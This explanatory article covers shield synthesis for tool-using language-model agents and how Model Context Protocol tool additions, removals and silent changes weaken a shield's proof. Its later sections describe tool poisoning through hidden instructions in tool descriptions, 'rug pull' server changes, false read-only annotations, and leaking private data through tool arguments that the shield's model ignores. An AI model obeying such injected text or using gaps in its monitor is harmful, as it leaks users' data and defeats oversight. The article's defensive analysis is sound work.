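# Shield synthesis when an agent's tools change at runtime

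## What is a shield, and why is it built for a fixed list of actions?

A shield is a program that checks every action an automated agent proposes before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces those that could lead to a breach of formal rules. Engineers write down the rules and a model of how actions change the situation, and an algorithm uses these to compute which actions are acceptable in each situation. This computation is called shield synthesis. It is appealing because it provides a mathematical proof that, if the model is right, the rules hold whatever the agent proposes. The idea began in hardware design and later spread to machine learning and robotics. Researchers now also build shields for language models that act through software tools. Because those tools can change after deployment, it is important to know what the proof covers.

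A language model by itself only produces text. A tool is an external function, such as one that sends an email or reads a file, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. Surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next call. A model working in this loop is a tool-using agent. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a shield for agents that follow company procedures, represents each call as a tool paired with values for its arguments, such as the route and class of a flight. One special call, `done`, ends the run. A shield's action alphabet is the list of actions that its rules and its model refer to.

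### An office agent with five actions

Take an agent that handles documents in an office. Its action alphabet has five entries:

- `read_private` opens a confidential file.
- `send_external` sends a message to someone outside the company.
- `share_link` opens a public link to a harmless document.
- `revoke_link` closes any link that is open.
- `done` ends the run.

Rule 1 forbids `send_external` once the agent has read private data. Rule 2 forbids `done` while a link is open. Every run must also end in `done` within six calls, counting `done`.

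To apply these rules, a shield only needs to track whether the agent has read private data and whether a link is open. These two yes-or-no facts give four states. The example ignores arguments, so `send_external` is one action regardless of the recipient. Real shields cannot always ignore them. Anand and colleagues check arguments separately with a constraint solver, because an argument such as a text string can take too many values to fit in a finite list.

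### Writing the rules as formulas

Shield synthesis needs rules without ambiguity, and the usual language for them is linear temporal logic. This is ordinary true-or-false logic plus operators for time. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "now or at some later step". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the demands on the office agent become:

- Rule 1: G(`read_private` → G ¬`send_external`)
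- Rule 2: G(`link_open` → ¬`done`)
- Finishing: F `done`

The formula for Rule 1 means that if the agent reads private data at any step, it never sends anything outside from that step on. Computer security researchers have long known this rule. In 2000, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed a ban on sending after a file read as a diagram with two nodes, one for the time before the read and one for the time after it.

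Rules 1 and 2 are safety rules, meaning that something bad must never happen. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues give the exact definition, which is that any run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once an email has gone out after a private read, no later action can undo the violation.

By contrast, no finite stretch of a run can violate F `done`, because the agent might still call `done` next. This makes F `done` a liveness property. Liveness properties are a problem for shields, because Schneider proved that a mechanism that can do no more than watch a run and cut it off can enforce only safety properties. The standard solution is to set a deadline, which is the purpose of the limit of six calls. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly and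 colleagues, 2016) notes that "eventually" can be replaced by "within at most k steps", which is a safety property, and that any system meeting the deadline also meets the original requirement.

The limit also turns Rule 2 into an obligation, something the agent must do before it may finish. Without the limit, an agent could open a link, leave it open and keep working forever without breaking Rule 2. The agent now has to call `revoke_link` early enough to call `done` within the limit. Anand and colleagues call an unmet obligation of this kind an "open duty", and their shield blocks `done` while one remains.

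Deadlines also help a shield decide when to step in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is hard for liveness in general, because a shield may force a useful action too early, when the agent might have taken it unprompted a little later. Under a call limit, the shield can wait until the last moment at which closing the link still leaves a call for `done`.

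### Turning the rules into a game

Building a shield also requires a finite model that lists the possible outcomes of each action in each state. In the office example, `read_private` sets the fact "private data read" to true, `share_link` sets "link open" to true, `revoke_link` sets it to false, and `send_external` changes neither fact. The model leaves out everything the rules do not depend on, such as what the email was about. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this pruning because the computation soon becomes too large without it.

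Synthesis treats the model as a two-player game called a safety game. The agent picks an action, then the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model lists for that action. The agent loses if play ever reaches a bad position. The environment isn't really hostile, but synthesis treats it as an opponent so that any guarantee holds for every outcome in the model, however unlikely.

Because of the call limit, a position in the office game combines one of the four states with the number of calls left, from six down to one, which makes 24 positions. There is also a finished position, which is good and leads only to itself. The bad positions are those where Rule 1 or Rule 2 has been broken, or where no calls are left and the run is unfinished.

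The central object is the winning region, written W: the positions from which the agent can keep to the rules whatever the environment does. Let S be the set of positions, Bad the bad ones, A the action alphabet, and Post(s, a) the set of all possible outcomes of action a in position s. Then:

**W = the largest set X ⊆ S \ Bad such that, for every s in X, some action a in A has Post(s, a) ⊆ X**

In words, W is the largest set of non-bad positions in which some action keeps every outcome inside the set. (A largest one always exists, since the union of two sets with this property has the property as well.) The shield then follows directly:

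**Allowed(s) = all actions a in A with Post(s, a) ⊆ W**

To compute W, the algorithm starts with all the non-bad positions and deletes those in which no action works. If one call is left and no link is open, `done` ends the run properly, so the position stays. If a link is open, `done` breaks Rule 2, and each of the other four actions uses up the last call without finishing. The algorithm therefore deletes the two positions that fit this case, one with private data read and one without. It then checks whether any other position now has no action that works. With two calls left and a link open, `revoke_link` leads to a position with one call left and no link, which is still in the set. No other position is deleted, so W contains 22 of the 24 positions, plus the finished one.

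The table gives the complete shield. Each number is the fewest remaining calls, including the current one, at which the shield allows the action.

| Action | Nothing read, no link | Private data read, no link | Nothing read, link open | Private data read, link open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_private` | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `send_external` | 2 | blocked | 3 | blocked |
| `share_link` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
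| `revoke_link` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `done` | 1 | 1 | blocked | blocked |

Some of these entries go beyond the wording of the rules. No rule explicitly forbids `share_link`, yet the shield blocks it when two calls are left, because sharing a link would leave only one call and the agent would need two, one to revoke the link and one to finish. In one possible run, the agent reads a private file and shares a link, leaving four calls. It proposes `send_external`, which the shield blocks, and then reads two more private files. With two calls left and a link still open, the shield allows only `revoke_link`, followed by `done`.

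Looking ahead in this way is the main advantage of synthesis over a plain list of prohibitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and each change of setting must last at least three seconds to protect the valve. The shield synthesised from the resulting 602-state game blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that was not written into the rules.

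Solving the game takes little time relative to the size of its graph, but the graph can be very large. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a search backwards from the bad states that takes time linear in the size of the graph, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, gives the bound as the number of states times the number of actions. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so twenty facts give more than a million. Bloem, Egly and colleagues note that the worst case is exponential in the length of the rules.

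### What the proof establishes

Induction over the steps shows that such a shield works. The run starts in W, which contains no bad position. By the definition of W, the shield allows at least one action in every position of W, so the agent never gets stuck. Every action it allows leads to another position in W, whatever the outcome, so no run ever reaches a bad position. If the starting position lies outside W, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues see no practical remedy except to require a weaker guarantee.

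The shield is also permissive, meaning it blocks no more than the rules require. The environment can force a breach from any position outside W, so under the model an action with even one outcome outside W is a real risk. *Towards Responsible AI* states the classical result that a safety game has at most one maximally permissive strategy, which depends only on the current state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same point for blocked actions by showing that for each one there is a world consistent with the model in which permitting it would leave some chance of a later violation, no matter how the agent behaved afterwards.

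These results depend on the model, in which `revoke_link` has so far always worked. If the model also includes failure as a possible outcome, with the link staying open, the environment can choose failure every time. All twelve positions with an open link then drop out of W, and the shield never allows `share_link`. That is correct for the revised model but probably useless in an office. For cases where planning for the worst case is too strict, Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that allow an action if the chance of a breach within a set number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. Leaving out a revocation failure that can really happen is more dangerous than including one unnecessarily, because the shield will then let the agent share a link that it may be unable to close.

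One more condition concerns how the shield intervenes. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can check the choice afterwards and replace a bad action with an allowed one. Alshiekh and colleagues construct both versions. A language-model agent may instead receive a refusal and try again, but Anand and colleagues found that an agent told only "no" can keep proposing blocked calls and never complete its task. In the office example, blocked calls break no rule but also don't close a link, so refusals alone ensure only that the agent can always still finish properly. To ensure that it does finish, the shield must at some point make the `revoke_link` and `done` calls itself. MENTOR takes a middle course by also advising the agent which call would move the task forward.

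### Where the action list enters

The fixed list comes from the method's origins in hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for circuits too complex to verify in full. Its opening example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The shield reads the controller's signals and corrects errors, such as giving both roads a green light. It must do so immediately because a circuit, unlike a program, cannot be halted while someone investigates. The shield already had to ensure that the properties always hold and to interfere as little as possible. The alphabet consisted of all combinations of values on the circuit's input and output wires. Those wires don't change once a chip is finished, so there was no reason to let the alphabet change.

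Alshiekh and colleagues applied the construction to learning agents and kept the action set finite. MENTOR follows the same pattern for language models. Its developers build the shield once for each manual and each set of tools and reuse it for every task.

The construction uses the list of actions in the rules, the transitions and the definition of W. Rule 1 refers to `send_external` by name, so the formula would still be satisfied if private data left the company through some other tool. The transitions depend on the list because Post(s, a) is defined only for actions in A. They connect `share_link` with the fact `link_open`, and without that connection Rule 2 would have nothing to apply to. The definition of W includes the words "some action a in A". Ten of the 22 winning positions have an open link, and they belong to W only because `revoke_link` is on the list.

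Suppose the agent proposes a call to a tool that is not in A. The shield would have to check whether every outcome of the call stays in W, but it can't, because the model lists no outcomes for that call. The proof gives no support for allowing the call, even if the tool is harmless, because each step of the induction starts from an action in A. A programmer can still decide how the software should handle such a call, and that decision may be a sensible one, but the proof doesn't cover it.

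## How do an agent's tools change after deployment?

Many agents get their tools from servers that other organisations run and update on their own schedule, so the office agent could meet an unlisted tool even if its developers never added to its original five. The main standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. It lets an agent discover and call the tools of any server that follows the standard. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026).

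### How an agent learns which tools exist

The software around the model, called the client, sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the tool's arguments and their types. It can also contain annotations about the tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. The client passes the definitions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. A shield has to check the call before the client sends this request.

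Neither a tool's definition nor a call to it has a field for the tool's version. So if a server replaces the tool behind `share_link` after the client has fetched the tool list, a call written for the old tool goes to the new one. The server should return an error if the name no longer exists or the arguments no longer fit, but otherwise the call runs.

Tool names are unique only within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart. A server's self-reported name is not a safe prefix, because two servers may report the same one. A rule about `send_external` therefore has to identify the server as well as the tool.

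A server can change its list of tools at any time. According to the November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a server can declare in advance that it will announce changes. A server that has declared this should send the client a `notifications/tools/list_changed` notice when its list changes. The notice doesn't include the new definitions or identify the affected tools. To find out what changed, the client has to send `tools/list` again and compare the reply with its old copy.

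### The revision of July 2026

Until July 2026, a client connecting to a remote server began with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session identifier that tied the client to one running copy of the server. Servers could also tailor their tool lists to the session, for instance by offering only a `login` tool until the user had logged in. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs to answer it, so any copy of the server can handle it. Hefner and Roth (2025) argued for this change in *Make MCP Stateless*, mainly because sessions made it hard to spread traffic over many machines.

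Since the change, a server's tool list must not vary between connections or because of earlier requests on the same connection. It may still vary with the caller's permissions, so a server can hide `send_external` from users who aren't allowed to use it. Two agents with the same permissions should therefore get the same list at the same moment, and an operator could prepare one shield for both. The list may still change over time, including while an agent is working.

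To receive change notices, a client must now send a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged: true`, and the server must not send types of notice that the client hasn't requested. The subscription ends when the connection closes. The revision also removed the means of resuming a broken stream, so a client that reconnects has to fetch the tool list again to find out whether it missed a notice.

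A second mechanism serves clients that don't subscribe. Every tool list must now include a freshness time, `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may reuse the list before asking again. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) models this on how web browsers cache pages and calls the value "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee". A server may change its tools before the time runs out.

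Suppose the office client fetches a list at 10:00 with a freshness time (`ttlMs`) of five minutes, and the server redefines `send_external` at 10:01. If the client has subscribed, it should receive a notice and fetch the list again immediately. Otherwise it may use the old definition until 10:05, or even longer, because McCaffrey allows clients to keep using an expired list when they try to fetch a new one and fail. So `ttlMs` doesn't firmly limit how outdated a shield's information can be.

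Long tool lists cause another problem because the client requests them one page at a time. Each page has its own freshness time, and nothing guarantees that the pages match. If the server changes its tools between requests, the client can get a list with duplicates or gaps, which may not match the tools the server offered at any single moment. McCaffrey advises clients that need a consistent list to start again from the first page. A shield that takes its action alphabet from the list would need to do this.

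Both sets of rules are in use. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, clients built with the official TypeScript kit still perform the 2025 handshake by default. Clients also differ in how they handle notices. In a post on the user forum of Cursor, a coding assistant, a developer reported that its command-line client ignored them. The developer's test server began with one tool. Calling that tool added a second and triggered a notice, but the second tool remained unavailable until the developer restarted the session. A reply noted that the specification implies that clients should fetch the list again but doesn't require it. Missing an added tool is mostly an inconvenience, but a client that ignores all notices would also miss a removed or redefined tool, which matters more for a shield.

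### Five kinds of change

The table sorts changes to the office agent's tools by what happens to the tool and by whether the client could notice. Both distinctions are useful for a shield.

| Kind of change | Office example | What a newly fetched tool list shows |
|---|---|---|
| Added | `upload_file` appears | A new name |
| Removed | `revoke_link` disappears | A missing name |
| Redefined | `share_link` gains an argument for sharing a whole folder | The same name with a different definition |
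| Changed in behaviour | `share_link` starts to expose a document's earlier drafts, under the same definition | No difference |
| Moved to another host | The server's name now leads to a machine at a different web address | No difference, if the new host publishes the same definitions |

A single update can combine several of these changes. Renaming a tool looks to the client like a removal plus an addition, and developers who redefine a tool have usually changed its code as well. A client can detect a redefinition only if it has kept the old definition to compare with. When only the behaviour changes, the definition stays the same, and the server's version may too, because the program may rely on an online service that changes.

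The set of available tools can also change without any update to a server. A user may connect the agent to another server, or an administrator may change the user's permissions. If a server breaks down, the agent can't use its tools, even though the client may still list their definitions.

### How often do tools change?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced how tool definitions changed across 9,273 versions of 515 servers that they could install and run. The versions came from npm, a public library of software packages. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, so fewer than half remained unchanged. Servers tended to gain tools over time, while individual tools gained arguments and longer descriptions. The most common changes were rewritten descriptions and new tools.

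These percentages compare each server's first version with its latest, and the time between the two varies, so they can't be converted to a monthly rate. They also describe what developers published, which isn't always what agents encountered, because an installed copy of a server gets the new tools only when it updates.

Users have less control over servers that run on someone else's machines. Liu and colleagues tested remote servers from 1,869 code repositories every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute the fall mainly to updates that caused compatibility problems. That is plausible, but their evidence is a rise in general error messages such as "bad request", which can have other causes. An agent that relied on a failed server lost that server's tools, whatever the cause.

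Two further studies used the official MCP registry, a public directory that clients can use to find servers. An entry gives a server's name, a short description, and the software package or web address needed to reach it, but not the server's tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, checked 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Both studies therefore measure changes to the directory entry, not to the list of tools that a server returns in response to `tools/list`.

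Kraishan's census covered the whole registry as it stood in August 2026, with 21,643 servers. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, which made it possible to compare each version with the next. Among those 8,900 servers:

- 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses at least once.
- 40.6% had made at least one silent change, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.
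- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had redirected their web address to a different host while keeping their registered name.

Many of the "silent" changes may be no more than better wording, since Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. The redirections matter more for security because the same name now leads to a machine that may belong to someone else. Kraishan expects that most were routine moves, but points out that neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

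The percentages also exclude the 12,743 servers with only one version, since there was nothing to compare. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed their entry and 1.7% had redirected it.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked the same registry using 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026, which covered 19,099 servers. On average over 60 starting dates, 11.9% of the servers present had entries that changed at some point in the next 30 days. Three periods that didn't overlap gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%, so the figure is fairly stable. Descriptions changed much less often, at 3.3% in 30 days.

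Three quarters of the servers that Bharti observed often enough never changed their entry during the 89 days, while the busiest 5% made 61% of all changes. Extrapolating from the daily rate therefore overestimates how many servers change over a month. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%. The measured share is only a third of that because the same servers keep changing. New servers changed most often. In one group that Bharti could follow from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth.

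A rate of 11.9% a month is low for a single server, but agents often use several. If an agent used ten servers that each changed independently at this rate, the chance that at least one entry would change within 30 days would be about 72%. An operator can lower that chance by choosing older, more stable servers.

Bharti stresses that a server can change its tools without changing its registry entry, so the registry data do not show that three quarters of servers have stable tools. The high share of modified tools in the npm histories suggests that such changes may be common. The registry also contains indirect evidence of tool changes, because 861 servers state their number of tools in their descriptions. Bharti counted 248 increases in that number and only 17 decreases. Servers that advertise their tool count may not be typical, but the direction agrees with the growth that Liu and colleagues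 found.

The most useful figure for the office agent, whose runs last at most six calls, would be how often a live tool list changes during a run, but none of the three studies measured this. They also can't show how often a tool's behaviour changes while its definition stays the same, because they compared published definitions and registry entries rather than what the tools did.

### How changed tools affect an agent's work

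Liu and colleagues also tested how well agents cope when their tools change. They prepared 201 tasks for 123 servers, averaging about four tool calls each. Many old server versions no longer ran, so they had a language model rewrite the servers' code. In each round, the model made one type of change seen in the real histories, such as adding a tool or altering an argument, with instructions to keep the original functions working. Another model scored the agents' results from 1 to 10 on the original servers, after three rounds of changes, and after five.

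After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average score fell 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 14.4%, from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell only about 5%. These scores measure whether an agent completed its task, so a lower score doesn't mean that it made more dangerous calls.

Adding a tool caused the largest average loss, 0.96 points, while removing one caused a loss of only 0.13. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect of removals to the fact that developers usually remove redundant tools. The agents made about 35% more mistakes in planning their steps and in interpreting results, but they didn't choose unsuitable tools or write malformed calls much more often than before.

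A task to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai shows how a small redefinition can have this effect. The original `get-tickets` tool accepted a station's name or code, and the agent used it to get all trains between the two cities. The redefined tool still accepted both, but its definition added that the agent could look up the code with another tool. The agent did so, searched only between one station in each city, and missed the other trains. Its score fell from full marks to 5, although its original call would still have worked.

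Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 real historical versions of servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones, and the two Claude models also did worse on the historical versions. The researchers take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same problems as simulated ones. But because the models scored lower on the older versions, the test shows that results depend on the server version, not that updates usually make a server harder to use.

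## What happens to a shield's guarantee when a tool is added, removed or altered?

A tool change affects a shield's guarantee by changing the winning region W, the set of positions from which the agent can always keep to the rules. Adding a tool gives the agent another option, so W can only grow or stay the same, while removing one can only shrink W or leave it unchanged. If a tool starts to behave differently, W can grow or shrink, and if nobody notices, the shield keeps using a W that may be wrong.

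The proofs all use the idea of a *self-sustaining* set. A set of non-bad positions is self-sustaining if, from each position in it, the agent has some action whose outcomes all stay in the set. W is by definition the largest self-sustaining set, and it contains all the others.

### Adding a tool

Suppose a server adds a tool while the old tools keep their outcomes and the rules stay the same. Each position in W still has the action that kept the run inside W, so W is still self-sustaining. The new winning region, W′, contains every self-sustaining set and therefore contains W:

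**Addition: W ⊆ W′**

The old shield also stays sound, meaning that no run under its control can reach a bad position, provided the agent never calls the new tool. The shield allows only old actions, and these still lead only to positions in W, so the induction works as before. A policy of blocking every unlisted tool (default-deny) would meet this condition, whoever added the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on servers with sessions, in which someone who has obtained a session identifier could leave a client with tools that its user didn't know were enabled. Blocking those tools would prevent the agent from breaking the rules with them.

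However, the old shield may now block more than it needs to. Suppose the office server adds `revoke_and_done`, which closes any open link and then ends the run in one call. The two positions with one call left and a link open used to be lost but are now winning, so W′ contains all 24 positions. The agent could now safely share a link with two calls left, but the old shield still requires three. The old shield blocks seven combinations of action and position that have become safe, all with two calls left: `share_link` in all four states, `read_private` in the two states with an open link, and `send_external` when a link is open and the agent has read nothing private.

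To remove these unnecessary blocks, engineers have to add the new tool to the model and recompute the shield. This is riskier than ignoring the tool, because the new shield depends on a correct description of what the tool does. For example, `upload_file` copies a document to an outside website. Rule 1 names only `send_external`, so if the engineers model `upload_file` as an action that changes no facts, the new shield will allow uploads after the agent has read private data, which the old shield would have blocked.

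A server's annotations don't prove what its tools do. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that an untrusted server can label a tool that deletes files with `readOnlyHint: true`, the hint for a tool that changes nothing. If a shield is computed from a false hint, its proof is valid for the tool the hint describes but doesn't cover what the actual tool does.

Some tools remain unusable even when the model is correct. A tool that can run any program could read a private file and send it out in a single call. If that is a breach under the model, the tool has a possible bad outcome in every position, and a shield designed for the worst case will never allow it.

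A new tool may also require a new fact in the model. If `grant_access` gives a colleague temporary access that the agent must withdraw before finishing, the model must include whether access is outstanding. This doubles the number of positions from 24 to 48. The additional 24 are unreachable under the old shield, because only the new tool can make the new fact true. Each old position corresponds to the new position in which the old facts are the same and no access is outstanding. With positions matched this way, the same proof applies.

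### Removing a tool

After a removal, the new winning region W′ is self-sustaining using only the remaining tools. The agent had all of those tools before, so W′ was already self-sustaining under the old list, and W must contain it:

**Removal: W′ ⊆ W**

Every action that the old shield blocked is therefore still unsafe, but some of those it allowed may have become unsafe too.

**Removing a tool leaves W unchanged exactly when every position in W has another allowed action.** Those other actions keep W self-sustaining. If some position has no other allowed action, every remaining action there can lead out of W, so W is no longer self-sustaining and shrinks.

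In the office example, the server could remove `read_private`, `send_external` or `share_link` without shrinking W, because none of them is ever the only choice the old shield allows. Removing `done` would leave no way to finish, so every unfinished position would drop out of W.

Removing `revoke_link` shrinks W from 22 positions to 12, none of which has an open link. With two calls left and a link open, `revoke_link` is the only action the old shield allows, so without it both such positions drop out of W, one with private data read and one without. With three calls left and a link open, every remaining action then breaks a rule or leads to a position that has dropped out, so these positions drop out too. The same happens with four, five and six calls left.

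A shield recomputed from this region blocks `share_link` in every position. New runs start with no link open, so they are still safe and can finish. The old shield would let the agent share a link whenever at least three calls were left, but once two were left, it would allow only `revoke_link`, which the server no longer offers.

A run that already has an open link when the tool disappears is worse off, because none of the four remaining tools closes the link. The agent must either call `done` with the link open or use up its calls without finishing, so no shield can make that run comply. Handling runs caught in the middle of a task is a separate problem.

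A server breakdown has the same effect as a removal for as long as it lasts. Operators can prepare for one by providing a second link-closing tool on another server. This is less restrictive than adding failure to the model, which would rule out `share_link` altogether. With both tools on the list, no position depends on either one alone, so losing one leaves W unchanged, although losing both still has the full effect of a removal.

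A fault can also remove an action in just one position. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) studied such losses in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* because actuators can fail temporarily or permanently. Engineers would normally have to solve the game again when an action disappears, but a compact description of many winning strategies can sometimes make this unnecessary.

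### When the agent can always stop safely

Losing `revoke_link` does so much damage because Rule 2 makes it unsafe to stop while a link is open. Removing tools is mostly harmless when no rule requires the agent to do something before it stops.

Suppose the agent has an action `stop` in every non-bad position. It always works, and it leads to a stopped position that is not bad and that the run never leaves. The set of all non-bad positions is then self-sustaining, because `stop` keeps the run inside it. No winning region can be larger than this set, so:

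**Safe stop: W = S \ Bad**

The shield can now allow every action that has no bad outcome at the next step, without checking further ahead, because the agent can always stop afterwards. Removing any tool except `stop` leaves W unchanged. The client should therefore provide `stop` itself, so that no server can remove it.

The office example satisfies these conditions if the engineers drop Rule 2 and keep everything else. Then `done` is safe in all 24 positions, and all 24 are winning. The shield only has to block `send_external` after a private read and make sure the last available call is `done`. The server could remove `revoke_link` without affecting this.

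The monitors that Schneider analysed work this way. Hardware shields can't because, as Bloem and colleagues explain, they cannot halt, insert time steps or delete them.

With Rule 2 back in place, `done` is unsafe in positions with an open link, and only a weaker version of the general result holds. A position from which the agent can safely call `done` stays in W whichever other tools are removed. Removing a tool other than `done` can therefore take only positions with an unmet obligation out of W, which in the office means those with an open link. Operators checking which removals are dangerous can start with the tools that meet obligations. They could also use links that expire automatically, but a link might then stay open for a while after the run, which Rule 2 as written forbids.

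### Altering a tool

For the purposes of the proof, an altered tool is a new tool even if it keeps its name, so engineers can treat the change as a removal followed by an addition. The removal may shrink W and the addition may enlarge it, so W may end up larger than it was, smaller, or with some states gained and others lost.

Renaming a tool affects the shield in two steps. If the server renames `revoke_link` to `unshare`, W falls from 22 positions to 12, then returns to 22 once the engineers add `unshare` to the model with the same outcomes as `revoke_link`. Until they do, the shield has to block `share_link`, even though the server can still close links.

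If the engineers know the altered tool's new outcomes, they may not need to solve the whole game again. They can check whether all the new outcomes lie in W at every position where the old shield allows the tool. If so, every allowed action still keeps the run in W, and the old shield remains sound. A bug fix that only rules out some earlier outcomes always passes this check.

A version of `revoke_link` that sometimes fails does not pass, because a failure with two calls left takes the agent out of W. A failure with five calls left seems harmless, since it leaves four calls and, under the old shield, the agent could still recover from that position. The engineers then have to compute the game again, which removes from W every position with an open link.

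All this assumes that someone notices the change. Suppose `revoke_link` starts closing links only after an hour, but its definition stays the same. The agent calls `share_link`, then `revoke_link`, then `done`. The shield has recorded the link as closed, so it allows `done` while the link is still open. The run breaks Rule 2, even though every decision was correct according to the model.

The game's environment now has an outcome that is missing from the model, so the proof no longer applies and nobody can rely on the guarantee. A breach still isn't certain, because an agent that never shares a link will never encounter the new behaviour. An attacker may also make such a change on purpose. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a server for a product that stores passwords and other secrets, lists changes to what a remote server offers as a threat called a "rug pull".

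A shield that checked the link's real status after each call would catch the delayed revocation in time and could keep `done` blocked. But checking after the call is too late if `share_link` starts to expose a document's earlier drafts, because the first call has already published them. This also wouldn't violate the formulas for the two rules, because shared documents are harmless in the model.

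### Comparing the old and new tools in general

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied when one component can replace another without breaking the system around it. Ordinary methods check whether one system can match every step of the other. *Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) extended this to systems in which different parties control different moves. Its relation, called alternating simulation, covers the results for adding and removing tools as special cases.

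To apply it here, match positions under the old tools with positions under the new tools. Matched positions must agree on all the facts that the rules mention, and the starting positions must match. Then, for every old position s matched with a new position t:

**For every action a available in s, there is an action b available in t such that every outcome of b matches some outcome of a.**

*Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) describes this relation as a game with four moves. A challenger chooses an agent's action in the old system, and a defender matches it with an action in the new one. The challenger then chooses an outcome in the new system, and the defender must match it with an outcome in the old one. The relation holds if the defender can always reply.

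If it does hold, the agent has at least as much power under the new tools as before, and the environment has no more. Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo explain in *A Simpler Alternative* (2022) that any strategy that satisfies a temporal-logic rule in the old system can then be adapted to the new one. This result covers every rule about the matched facts, including liveness rules, whereas the results about W cover only safety rules.

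When a server adds a tool, the defender can always match each old action with itself. If a new fact, such as outstanding access, has to be added to the model, the defender uses the positions in which that fact is false. When the server removes `revoke_link`, the challenger wins by choosing that action while a link is open, because no remaining action closes the link and the defender can't match the result. When an old tool gains an outcome, the challenger chooses it, and the old system may have no match for the defender to use. After either a removal or an added outcome, the relation still holds from the new tools to the old ones, so W can only shrink.

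Computing the relation takes longer than solving one safety game. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of transitions, while solving a safety game takes linear time. An operator with a single shield would do better to solve the new game directly. The relation is more useful when many shields with different rules share the same tools, or when the matching is so obvious that nobody has to search for it.

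Interface automata, proposed in 2001, apply the same idea to software components. They describe the order in which a component accepts calls and the order in which it makes them. The environment controls the inputs and the component controls the outputs, so a replacement must meet opposite conditions for each. *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* (Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2002) states these conditions for a related kind of interface. The new component must accept every input the old one accepted and, given those inputs, may produce only outputs the old one could have produced. An older definition let the replacement accept fewer inputs, and Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that a working system could then deadlock after the swap.

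For a tool, the inputs are calls and the outputs are everything a call can cause, including changes to links and files. Suppose `share_link` gains an argument for sharing a whole folder. If the argument is optional and old calls work as before, the new version can safely replace the old one for those calls. A call that uses the folder argument counts as a new action, and the shield must block it until the engineers have modelled it. If the argument is required, the server rejects old calls, which has the same effect as removing the tool.

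When a tool is altered, a client can check from its schema whether it still accepts the old arguments, but the schema doesn't list every effect a call may have. An update can therefore pass every schema check and still introduce an outcome that the shield's model lacks.

### Connecting a server before using its tools

The addition result assumes that old tools keep their outcomes. Connecting a server can undermine this assumption even if the agent never calls the server's tools.

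The new tools' descriptions usually enter the model's context as soon as the client has fetched them. The July 2026 specification recommends that servers list unchanged tools in a fixed order, which, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), helps models reuse text they have already processed. In an attack known as tool poisoning, a description contains hidden instructions, which may make the agent propose different calls. This alone doesn't affect the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every sequence of calls the agent could propose.

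The model's simplifications are a weaker point. The office model ignores arguments, so it treats a normal call to `revoke_link` the same as one in which the agent has pasted a confidential file into an argument. If another company runs the server, that call sends private data outside without using `send_external`. A malicious tool description could contain instructions to do this.

Connecting a server can also change a fact directly. Suppose a third rule forbids `send_external` once the agent has seen text from an untrusted source. If the new descriptions come from such a source, the agent has seen untrusted text before making any calls. A shield that updates its facts only after tool calls would not record this. Model Context Protocol similarly warns that data theft becomes possible when an agent can read private data, sees untrusted content and can communicate externally. Users often combine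 servers, so the risk depends on everything connected in the session.

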